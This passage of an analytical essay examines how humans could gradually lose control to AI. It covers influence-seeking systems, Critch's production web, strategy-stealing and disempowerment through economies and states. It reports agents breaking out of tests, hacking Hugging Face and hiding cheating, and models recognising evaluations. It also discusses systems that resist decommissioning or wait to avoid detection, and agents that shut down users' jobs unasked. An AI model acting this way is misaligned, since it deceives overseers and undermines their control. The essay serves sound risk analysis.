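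The quiet ending requires systems in many separate institutions to keep obeying until no one can replace them, because a single early refusal would alert everyone. The violent ending only requires enough systems to fail in the same crisis. Christiano did not put much weight on the details of either story, since any precise picture of a catastrophe is very unlikely to be right.

### How dependence makes the handover hard to reverse

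In both endings people can no longer manage without the machines, and this could happen without any scheming by AI. Whether they can go back depends on whether they can hold out without the automated systems for as long as it takes to replace them. For example, a city might have three weeks' worth of food and a delivery network that people could run by hand after a week of preparation, which leaves two weeks to spare. Over the years, shops cut their stocks and the experienced dispatchers retire, until the city has food for four days but would need two months to restore deliveries, so it can no longer recover from a complete failure. Nobody has reason to notice, because deliveries have run better than ever in the meantime.

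As a company comes to depend on AI systems, it also loses the means to replace them. The insurer's directors can cancel their AI contracts as long as someone still knows how to assess a claim and can teach others. If AI systems also keep the records and recruit and train the staff, the directors need those systems' cooperation to replace them, and so have no practical way to use their legal right to take decisions back.

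Christiano found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand a linked failure unless they made a large, deliberate effort to depend less on fragile machines, which he thought might be very expensive. Spare staff and stores of food cost money every year and help only in a crisis that may never come. Still, reducing dependence seems easier than detecting hidden aims, because a society can prepare for a failure without knowing its cause, as hospitals do when they keep backup generators. A society that could cope without its AI systems would deny influence-seeking systems the opportunity they were waiting for, even if it never identified any of them.

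### Warning shots

A limited failure might alert people before they become that dependent on AI systems. Some such failures seem likely because companies want to deploy systems as soon as they are profitable, which may be well before the systems can foresee that misconduct will get them shut down. Christiano's examples are an automated company that runs off with the money and a law-enforcement system that seizes resources and resists attempts to decommission it.

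Fixing small AI failures could remove the warning signs without removing the danger. Christiano suspects that people may not manage an expensive response without a clear warning shot, and that if they handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one. Each fix removes clumsy misconduct, so the misconduct that remains is the kind people don't notice. Some systems might never be clumsy, because if training produced long-term planning early on, they would foresee being caught and wait. A decade without visible misconduct could therefore mean either that the fixes had worked or that the remaining systems were waiting.

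People may also get used to failures. *Catastrophe through Chaos* (Hobbhahn, 2025) imagines a near future in which AI agents regularly deceive their users and try to turn off their own safeguards. Some accidents kill people, but no failure is bad enough to outweigh the benefits, so developers compare the accidents to those of self-driving cars and carry on. Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the developers would be right about those early systems. The critics in his scenario worry about the more capable systems that come next.

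A bigger accident would get more attention, but it could also make people less able to respond. It might destroy infrastructure or discredit the agencies that have to deal with it. If AI advisers had misled politicians and spread disinformation, people would find it harder to agree on what had happened, let alone what to do about it. An accident is a useful warning only if it alarms people, leaves them able to respond, and has a cause clear enough that they fix the right problem.

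In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described OpenAI's case at a Senate hearing (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Hobbhahn, who also testified, told the senators that these were "warning shots."

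The incidents had more effect than his 2025 scenario would suggest. Before the end of July, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). By late September, both companies had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). The senators disagreed about slowing AI development, partly because of China. One of them, Josh Hawley, wanted to make companies liable for attacks by their agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). These proposals deal with systems that visibly misbehave, so nobody would have grounds to use them against a system that gained influence by doing good work.

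### What is known about current models

The incidents suggest recklessness more than patience. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and the company's other incidents to poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Christiano's influence-seekers would avoid conduct that led to Senate hearings. The OpenAI agents' attempts to hide their cheating are closer to his scenario, but they lasted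 only a few days, whereas his influence-seekers would pursue influence for years.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who complained that Anthropic told Congress the incidents resulted from misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then later backed away from that claim. Both explanations could be true, since a configuration error can give a model the opportunity to do harm without explaining why the model took it.

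Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, however, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

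In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

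A low rating on these grounds provides little evidence against the influence-seeking scenario, in which systems behave well because they are not yet strong enough to do otherwise. The rating also has to be reassessed for every new model. In June, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though its tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR still considered the catastrophic risk from them low.

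Newer models behave better in tests, but it isn't clear why. Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about whether newer models had learned to behave better or had realised they were being evaluated. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Recognising a test doesn't prove bad intentions, since a model with good intentions could do so too, but it does make good results less informative. Cotra adds that training may just have taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks.

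Larger searches have looked mainly for other kinds of misconduct. After its July disclosures, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But the scan first selected transcripts with signs of internet access, so it was designed to catch break-ins. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents inside four AI companies, focused on the risk that agents would start running outside their developers' control. An AI system seeking influence wouldn't need to break in anywhere or escape control, because it could gain enough influence through the work its owners gave it. Evidence that this was slowly happening would have to come from ordinary use, such as AI advisers recommending that people hand over more work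 to AI than the results justify.

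## How competition between automated firms could leave people out

People could also lose influence to AI systems that hide nothing, if AI-run companies outcompete the rest and end up doing business mainly with one another. Critch calls such a network a production web and describes how one could develop in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" here means that many actors hold power and none dominates.

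### From management software to a separate economy

The story begins with an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Several technology companies use it to build management assistants, which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants can direct staff without them and can even settle quarrels. The assistants spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at various levels, including some chief executives. Companies that hold back from adopting them fall behind.

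The most automated companies close deals faster, handle more of them and negotiate more inventively. They begin to trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities, and new manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. One company develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with very generous retirement packages. The network of automated companies can now run without input from other companies.

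Competition between automated companies gives people plenty of cheap goods. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace the payments that would have helped them understand what was going on. Worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawyers can't build an antitrust case either, because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well.

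By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

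Most of the early steps resemble ordinary commercial history, only faster. The last step is much harder to believe, since a company that sells to people has a reason to keep them alive. Critch argues that each company roughly maximises production because training rewarded only productive business practices. Once the companies sell to one another, production can keep growing even if people buy nothing.

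### Why stopping one company might change little

Critch's wider point is about what he calls robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend toward the same result whoever carries out their steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The group arrives even though different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up.

He retells the production web story with its events rearranged. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up with the payments, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, because competitive pressure to produce rewards whoever automates next.

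If the largest of ten competing haulage companies required a person to approve every contract, its customers would move to the other nine, as they would if a regulator closed it down. Critch therefore thinks that changing the direction of a whole industry can be easier than holding back one company. He would reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and also give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside. He admits that nobody has yet worked out what level is tolerable.

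The restaurant example is limited because its outcome depends on what the friends want. They arrive because most of them want to eat, just as a company that automates wins because customers want low prices and investors want returns. Critch's concept explains why changing one company may achieve little, but a technique that made every company's AI reliably serve its owners could still change the result.

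Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. Natural selection requires variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread, so it can happen without genes. AI development meets these conditions because developers make many versions of a system, build new ones from old ones, and keep the ones that sell. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and calls a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at people's expense, whatever the system's motives. By this definition, a system behaves selfishly when it helps its developers build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well, even if they asked it to.

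Hendrycks is surely right that selection takes place, but its direction depends on who does the selecting, as when farmers bred cattle over centuries to be docile. Human customers will often select systems that help them, except where they can't tell real help from a good imitation. Hendrycks's argument is stronger once AI-run companies choose most of the AI systems, so it better explains how a production web would get worse than how one would start.

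### How quickly automated firms could displace the rest

Suppose that automated firms produce 10% of output and grow at a yearly rate *g*, while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. The rest starts out nine times as large, so the two are equal after *t* years, when

((1 + *g*) / 1.03)^*t* = 9, or *t* = ln 9 / ln((1 + *g*) / 1.03).

| Growth of automated firms | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years | Years to reach half |
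|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | 15% | 46 |
| 15% | 16% | 25% | 20 |
| 30% | 26% | 53% | 9 |

A government might need ten years to notice a problem, pass a law and enforce it. If automated firms started with 10% of output and grew 8% a year, they would have 15% by then. If they grew 30% a year, they would have more than half. Slowing their growth would help much more than catching them early. At 30% growth, starting with 5% of output instead of 10% would delay their reaching half by only about three years, while cutting their growth to 15% would delay it by about ten.

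This can happen without anyone getting poorer. In the nine years of the fastest case, the rest of the economy grows by about a third, and people lose only their share of the total. Critch's ending also requires the automated firms to outbid people for land and water, or to ruin those resources. That is easier to imagine in the fastest case, because automated output would grow about twelvefold in those nine years and would need far more energy and materials.

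The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Existing companies can automate themselves, as they do in Critch's story, so the automated share could rise without any company outgrowing another. Shortages of electricity or computer chips could slow that rise. Half of output also isn't a threshold for losing control. A state that can still tax and close automated factories is in charge even if they produce 60% of everything, but a state that depends on a few of them for electricity may not be.

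### Whether aligned firms would still serve their owners

Christiano objected that the story never explains how the shareholders lose out. An automated company that did what its shareholders wanted would join the same trading network and produce just as efficiently, but would use the proceeds for their benefit. If food ran short, its AI chief executive would work as hard to secure food as it did to secure electricity. If it saw the economy heading for disaster, it would tell the board. He concluded that the systems in the story must be misaligned with their own users, and that fixing this misalignment is the most direct remedy.

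Christiano also thought that looking after people would slow a company's growth very little. The table above compares automated firms with firms run by people, but he was comparing automated firms that set something aside for people with ruthless ones that don't. If the ruthless firms start with 10% of output and grow at 30% a year while the others grow at 29%, the ruthless firms take about 285 years to reach half. His own example was an investor who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99%. He estimated that the investor's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share falls by slightly under a third, which strengthens his point.

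Critch replied that the real disadvantage is the time it takes to consult people. At first, an insurer's directors might meet their AI chief executive every week and correct its decisions. Rivals that skip such meetings act faster, so the directors switch to monthly meetings and then tell the system to carry on without them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but none manages to negotiate an agreement, and Critch cites antitrust law as one obstacle.

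He also treats alignment as a matter of degree, with small shortfalls that compound. If every decision preserved 99.99% of what people care about, only 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors and that they never cancel out, which are strong assumptions if the system is trying to help.

To Christiano, a system that keeps its directors happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. He and Critch disagree partly about what the word "misalignment" means, but also about how much effort it takes to keep an AI system in line with its owners, and neither offered measurements. The pressure Critch describes would be weak if a capable system could learn the directors' wishes in an hour a month, but severe if checking its decisions took people as long as making them.

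Critch also suggested that the parts of rival countries that maximise production might cooperate with each other better than the countries do, since they share the same simple goal. Christiano asked for an example and couldn't think of one that worked. An American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors, for instance, would lose money, and competition would drive it out of business.

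### How large a failure of coordination the slow version needs

A slow takeover gives people years to respond, so it can succeed only if they repeatedly fail to stop it. The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument against Critch. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced roughly two fifths of the world's output at the time, and he thought a handful of such powers could force a slowdown. They regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders would hear that they and everyone else were going to die. Shulman thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't.

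In 2021, Critch saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures, competing with each other, would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3%.

Shulman's objection is strong against human extinction, because leaders who believe the warning have every reason to prevent their own deaths. It is weaker against a smaller loss of human influence, because governments that would unite against extinction may not unite against a change that makes their voters richer every year, particularly when each gains by automating before its rivals. The objection also assumes that AI advisers are honest, which alignment research cannot yet ensure.

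### Whether people could copy a winning strategy

Christiano's optimism about aligned firms rests on an idea he examined in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), that people with equally capable aligned AI could do whatever a misaligned AI system does to gain influence. If people held 90% of the world's resources and misaligned systems held 10%, people could build the same factories, make the same investments and keep roughly 90%. They would keep flexible influence, such as money and computing power, which they could put to any use they later chose. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could steal the strategy.

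The assumption fails if some goals are easier to pursue than others. AI systems and institutions may be easier to build for goals that are easy to check, such as output. This is the condition most relevant to the production web, and it relates to the earlier problem with measurable targets. Groups with simple goals may also find it easier to cooperate.

People have weaknesses that machines don't. They need food and clean air, so a rival that needs neither can threaten them with pollution or war. Persuasive AI systems might talk people out of their resources. People may also make poor choices, and Christiano worried that some would hand their resources to a misaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. An aligned system that deferred to such choices would be at a competitive disadvantage.

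Even perfectly rational people could lose, because influence over the future isn't zero-sum. Suppose people and a rival AI system are equally strong. People value winning at 3, a world run by the rival at 2, and a ruined world at 0. The rival values winning at 3 and anything else at 0. People move first and can concede, pass, or take a gamble with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining the world. If they pass, the rival gets the same options, and if both pass, each side has a 50% chance of winning.

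The rival would gamble, because gambling is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and passing is worth only 1.5. If people pass, they can therefore expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Gambling would give them 1.8 and conceding gives them 2, so they concede. They could copy the rival's strategy, but they don't want to because they care what happens to the world if they lose. The result depends on the numbers, and people would gamble too if they valued a world run by the rival at less than 1.8.

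### Critch's estimates from 2024

By October 2024, Critch had become much more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave an 80% chance that developers would build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, before the end of 2029. He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first such systems and die out. He added 50% for a later, gradual handover of the Earth to AI, ending in extinction through pollution, depleted resources, war or all three. That left a 15% chance of survival. If people got through the first danger, he thought they had about a 77% chance (50 out of 65) of dying out from the gradual one. He expected the handover to become irreversible most likely in the 2030s, and the last people to die in the 2040s.

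These are Critch's own judgements at the end of 2024, and he didn't derive them from a model. He had also changed his explanation, and now expected that AI systems might well obey and that between 1% and 10% of people would willingly tolerate an economy that no longer needed humans. He calls this attitude successionism. It covers people who think humanity deserves to be replaced, who regard AI systems as humanity's children, or who care only about their own goals. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were comfortable with human extinction if it served some other goal.

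This version depends less on misaligned AI than the 2021 story did, because systems that obey successionist owners would be aligned with those owners. It also needs an explanation of how a small minority would prevail over everyone else. Critch argues that automation would make the minority richer and more powerful as automation progressed.

He divides the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, and industries that serve only people, such as healthcare, farming and education. He wants the second group to grow rich enough to lobby for human interests, and he co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason. But these industries get their money from people, so if people lost their economic power, hospitals and schools would lose theirs too.

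### How AI-run businesses have done

Real trials have so far shown little of the competitive advantage that starts the production web. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic reported that the model lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Newer models and better tools made the shop profitable within the year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, but the AI still had trouble with legal issues and with people who manipulated it.

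AI agents had more trouble running larger shops. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent based on Google's Gemini about $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and sometimes failed to order bread. By mid-May it had spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup, and made $5,700 in sales.

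Andon Labs also has a store in San Francisco, where an AI manager called Luna hires staff, chooses stock and sets prices while people greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written and forgotten (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) reported that by September the store had almost no customers and was losing money fast.

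The newest models haven't done better at running their own businesses. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, losing an average of $89 and making no sales. Another business, which sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which tracks the results.

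Many human founders would also be losing money after three days, so this last trial is weak evidence about which kind of manager is better. In all the trials, AI also had to do more than it does at the start of Critch's story, where software advises experienced managers. The trials are better evidence about the later stages, in which companies run themselves. Current models can set up a business quickly but struggle to keep one going, and the shops still relied on people to serve customers.

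### Groups of agents that do worse than one

Critch's claim that well-behaved parts can add up to a badly behaved whole has more support. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to either miss more cases or exceed the budget.

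With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But the gap wasn't always larger for more capable models. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

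The agents in the sepsis teams each did their own part without competing or scheming, but they were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it was missing sick patients, or fix it after noticing. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents, though they explained the gap on the news task much less well. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

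The production web has no project manager, and its companies have different owners. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to that situation by giving each user a separate agent and making the agents share a scarce resource. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. Separate agents also did worse in the other three settings, which involved a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes.

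The reasons varied. In the computing task, many agents in large teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. When agents placed a group order, one of them often completed it before reading a message about what another user wanted.

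Several remedies worked. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of the separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single agent achieved. A lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped with the computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared workspaces won't always have a lead agent or added instructions. Markets are even less likely to have either unless a government provides them.

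Both studies support Critch's view that the arrangement between agents can matter as much as the agents themselves, but they fit the rest of his scenario badly. The companies in a production web make deals with one another so well that they outpace every human institution, and they fail only at protecting people. The agents in *Worse Together* were bad at making deals of any kind, and companies run by them would probably lose to companies run by people. This may not last, because the improvements that would let such agents share a computing budget sensibly would also let automated companies trade with one another without human help.

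## Why people lose leverage when economies, states and cultures stop needing them

In Critch's production web scenario, companies stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to governments and cultures, and their theory of gradual disempowerment doesn't assume that AI is misaligned.

### The argument in steps

Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
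2. It happens partly because people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, buying and striking, and partly because the systems depend on people's work and consent.
3. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, the dependence ends, and votes and purchases then lose force too.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
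5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Money buys political influence, for example, and governments shape what people believe.
6. People would therefore probably lose the power to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently and perhaps until they could no longer feed themselves.

A mining company that needs 5,000 miners has a reason to keep the town's clinic open. If it replaces the miners with machines, the townspeople still have their votes and perhaps some shares, but the company loses nothing when the clinic closes. Kulveit and colleagues think the protection people get from being needed is underrated because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

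The third premise needs the most support. Retired people do little paid work, yet in most rich democracies they receive pensions and politicians court their votes, so people can keep political power after employers stop needing them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and their governments depend on those workers. Most of the dispute is about whether votes and property would still give people much influence if hardly anyone's work were needed.

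### Wages and spending

Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national output as pay, a share that has been stable for more than a century. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output, though the two figures overlap because workers spend most of what they earn. Kulveit and colleagues conclude from these figures, based on data available in 2024, that the economy mainly consists of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and she can pay because somebody finds her own work useful.

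Earlier machines took over particular tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which calculation to do. If AI also makes that choice, the person has less work to move on to. If this happened in most occupations, wages would shrink as a share of output, and most households would have to spend less unless they had other income. Strikes would lose their force because employers could carry on without the strikers. Boycotts would matter less because the boycotters would account for fewer sales. An industry that people refused to work in on moral grounds could use AI instead.

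Rising wages wouldn't prove that this danger had passed. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow while AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before it has automated the last ones. The model assumes that AI automates every task within a fixed time, so it illustrates a possible path but isn't evidence about whether the economy is on it.

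In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib argue that even if AI were better at every task, people could still earn good wages as long as AI systems had more valuable things to do than compete with people. Wages would fall if that valuable work ran out, or if AI and people needed the same scarce inputs, such as energy. They don't predict which will happen, and neither outcome is safe to assume.

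### Whether owning capital would be enough

Even if wages collapsed, people could still receive the income, because they own the companies that would collect it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, makes this its main objection to the economic argument. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the earnings at over 50% and give the money to people, whose AI advisers could invest it as skilfully as anyone. Because only a small fraction of people would own much capital, the notes predict that wealth would be extremely concentrated, though it would still belong to humans.

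Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay which argues that if everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return and today's inequalities last forever.

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects capital owners to lose ground as the landed aristocracy did. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, when factories and railways needed huge investments. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best. Most of the growth went to new firms they didn't own, many of which expanded by reinvesting their own profits. Landlords also knew what a field could yield and could charge a farmer nearly all of it, but they didn't know what a factory could earn, so industrialists kept the earnings beyond what landlords charged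 them.

Beren argues that existing owners can keep their share of a growing economy only if they capture all the new value. To see how much this matters, suppose people start out owning everything. AI systems keep a fraction *L* of the gains on people's capital and all the gains on their own. After the economy has doubled *n* times, people's share is

(1 − *L*/2)^*n*

| Gains that leak to AI systems (*L*) | People's share after ten doublings | People's wealth compared with the start |
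|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Ten doublings take about 234 years at 3% growth and 26 years at 30%. Any leak of new value away from people eventually reduces their share, as Beren says, but a small leak would take a very long time to do so. He thinks existing owners have probably captured less than half of the new value in past periods of growth. That rate would put people near the bottom row, immensely rich but with little economic power. He still expects most people to live better than they do now and to keep political power longer than economic power.

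The comparison with the aristocracy is incomplete, however, because the landowners lost their share to other people, who could own property and borrow against it. For people as a whole to lose out, AI systems would have to own things, and in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* Beren sees no reason why competition would bring that about. An owner can let an AI system make money without supervision and still keep the proceeds. Beren also sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that work for themselves, and worries more that they will arise through mistakes, hostile people, or a slow increase in the autonomy that companies allow.

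His point about managers is harder to answer. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more and care more about any single company. With AI managers in fast-growing industries that few people understand, that gap in knowledge and interest would widen, and people could lose practical control long before they lost ownership. In Britain, the tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how ministers spend it. However, British monarchs lost their power only after a civil war, an execution and a deposition, which suggests that owners who see their control slipping will fight for it.

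### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, so anyone who relies on capital also relies on the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they say rulers who wanted taxes and armies had to offer something in return. A country that competes with its neighbours needs educated workers and motivated soldiers, so its government builds schools and extends political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed two generations later. These two cases fit the claim that a government can strengthen its citizens for its own reasons, but they don't show how often this happens.

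Automation could weaken each kind of dependence. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government could neglect its citizens' skills without losing revenue. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while it removes the government, but automated forces might do neither. AI surveillance could help the police stop a protest before it started. AI systems that apply harsh rules exactly would replace officials who now use some discretion. AI could also draft laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them.

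Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will lose their incentive to invest in people. The title alludes to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people.

### How far the comparison with oil states holds

A rentier state is a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as a real example of their argument. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

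Goldstein and Salib reply that the comparison rests on a misreading of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who applied the term "rentier state" only to states that live on income from abroad and need few people to collect it. The typical Gulf government owns the oil and needs only a handful of citizens to help extract and sell it. If AI were privately owned, the government would have to tax the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike today. They add that Norway has great oil wealth, much of it under state control, and still has a responsive government.

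The number of people whose cooperation the government needs matters more than Beblawi's definition. If fifty million citizens each owned AI systems, a government that depended on taxing them would have to keep them reasonably content. If one company owned all the systems, the government would need only that company. Goldstein and Salib answer that voters could easily get the government to expropriate such a company and share out its wealth. They may be right, but people would then be relying entirely on their votes, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would remain effective on their own.

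Norway is also a limited test, because it was a well-established democracy before it found oil and it still taxes wages. Its history shows that democracy can survive large oil revenues. The Gulf monarchies show something closer to relative disempowerment, since their citizens receive generous benefits but have little say in government. People still staff the army and the ministries in Norway and the Gulf, so oil states can show what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, but not when it no longer needs their obedience. Both sides also argue from definitions and a few examples, which cannot separate the effect of oil from the rest of a country's history.

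### Ideas that no longer need human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas, customs and values compete to spread, and until now they could spread only through people. A good recipe spreads because it feeds those who use it, while a harmful belief can spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. The damage has a limit, because a belief that ruins its followers eventually has nobody left to spread it. The Shakers, an American sect that forbids sex, had to rely on converts and have almost died out.

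If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what circulates, an ideology could survive even if it destroyed the people who believed it. Ideas would also spread partly because they are easy for AI systems to process and pass on. AI can try out new variants of an idea much faster than people can learn to resist them. People took decades to become wary of mass email scams and addictive social media, and they might have far less time to adapt to persuasive AI companions.

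The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations that users posted and articles that journalists wrote about it became training data for later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much to spread it because they found it entertaining. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through the public record, but not that such patterns can thrive without a human audience.

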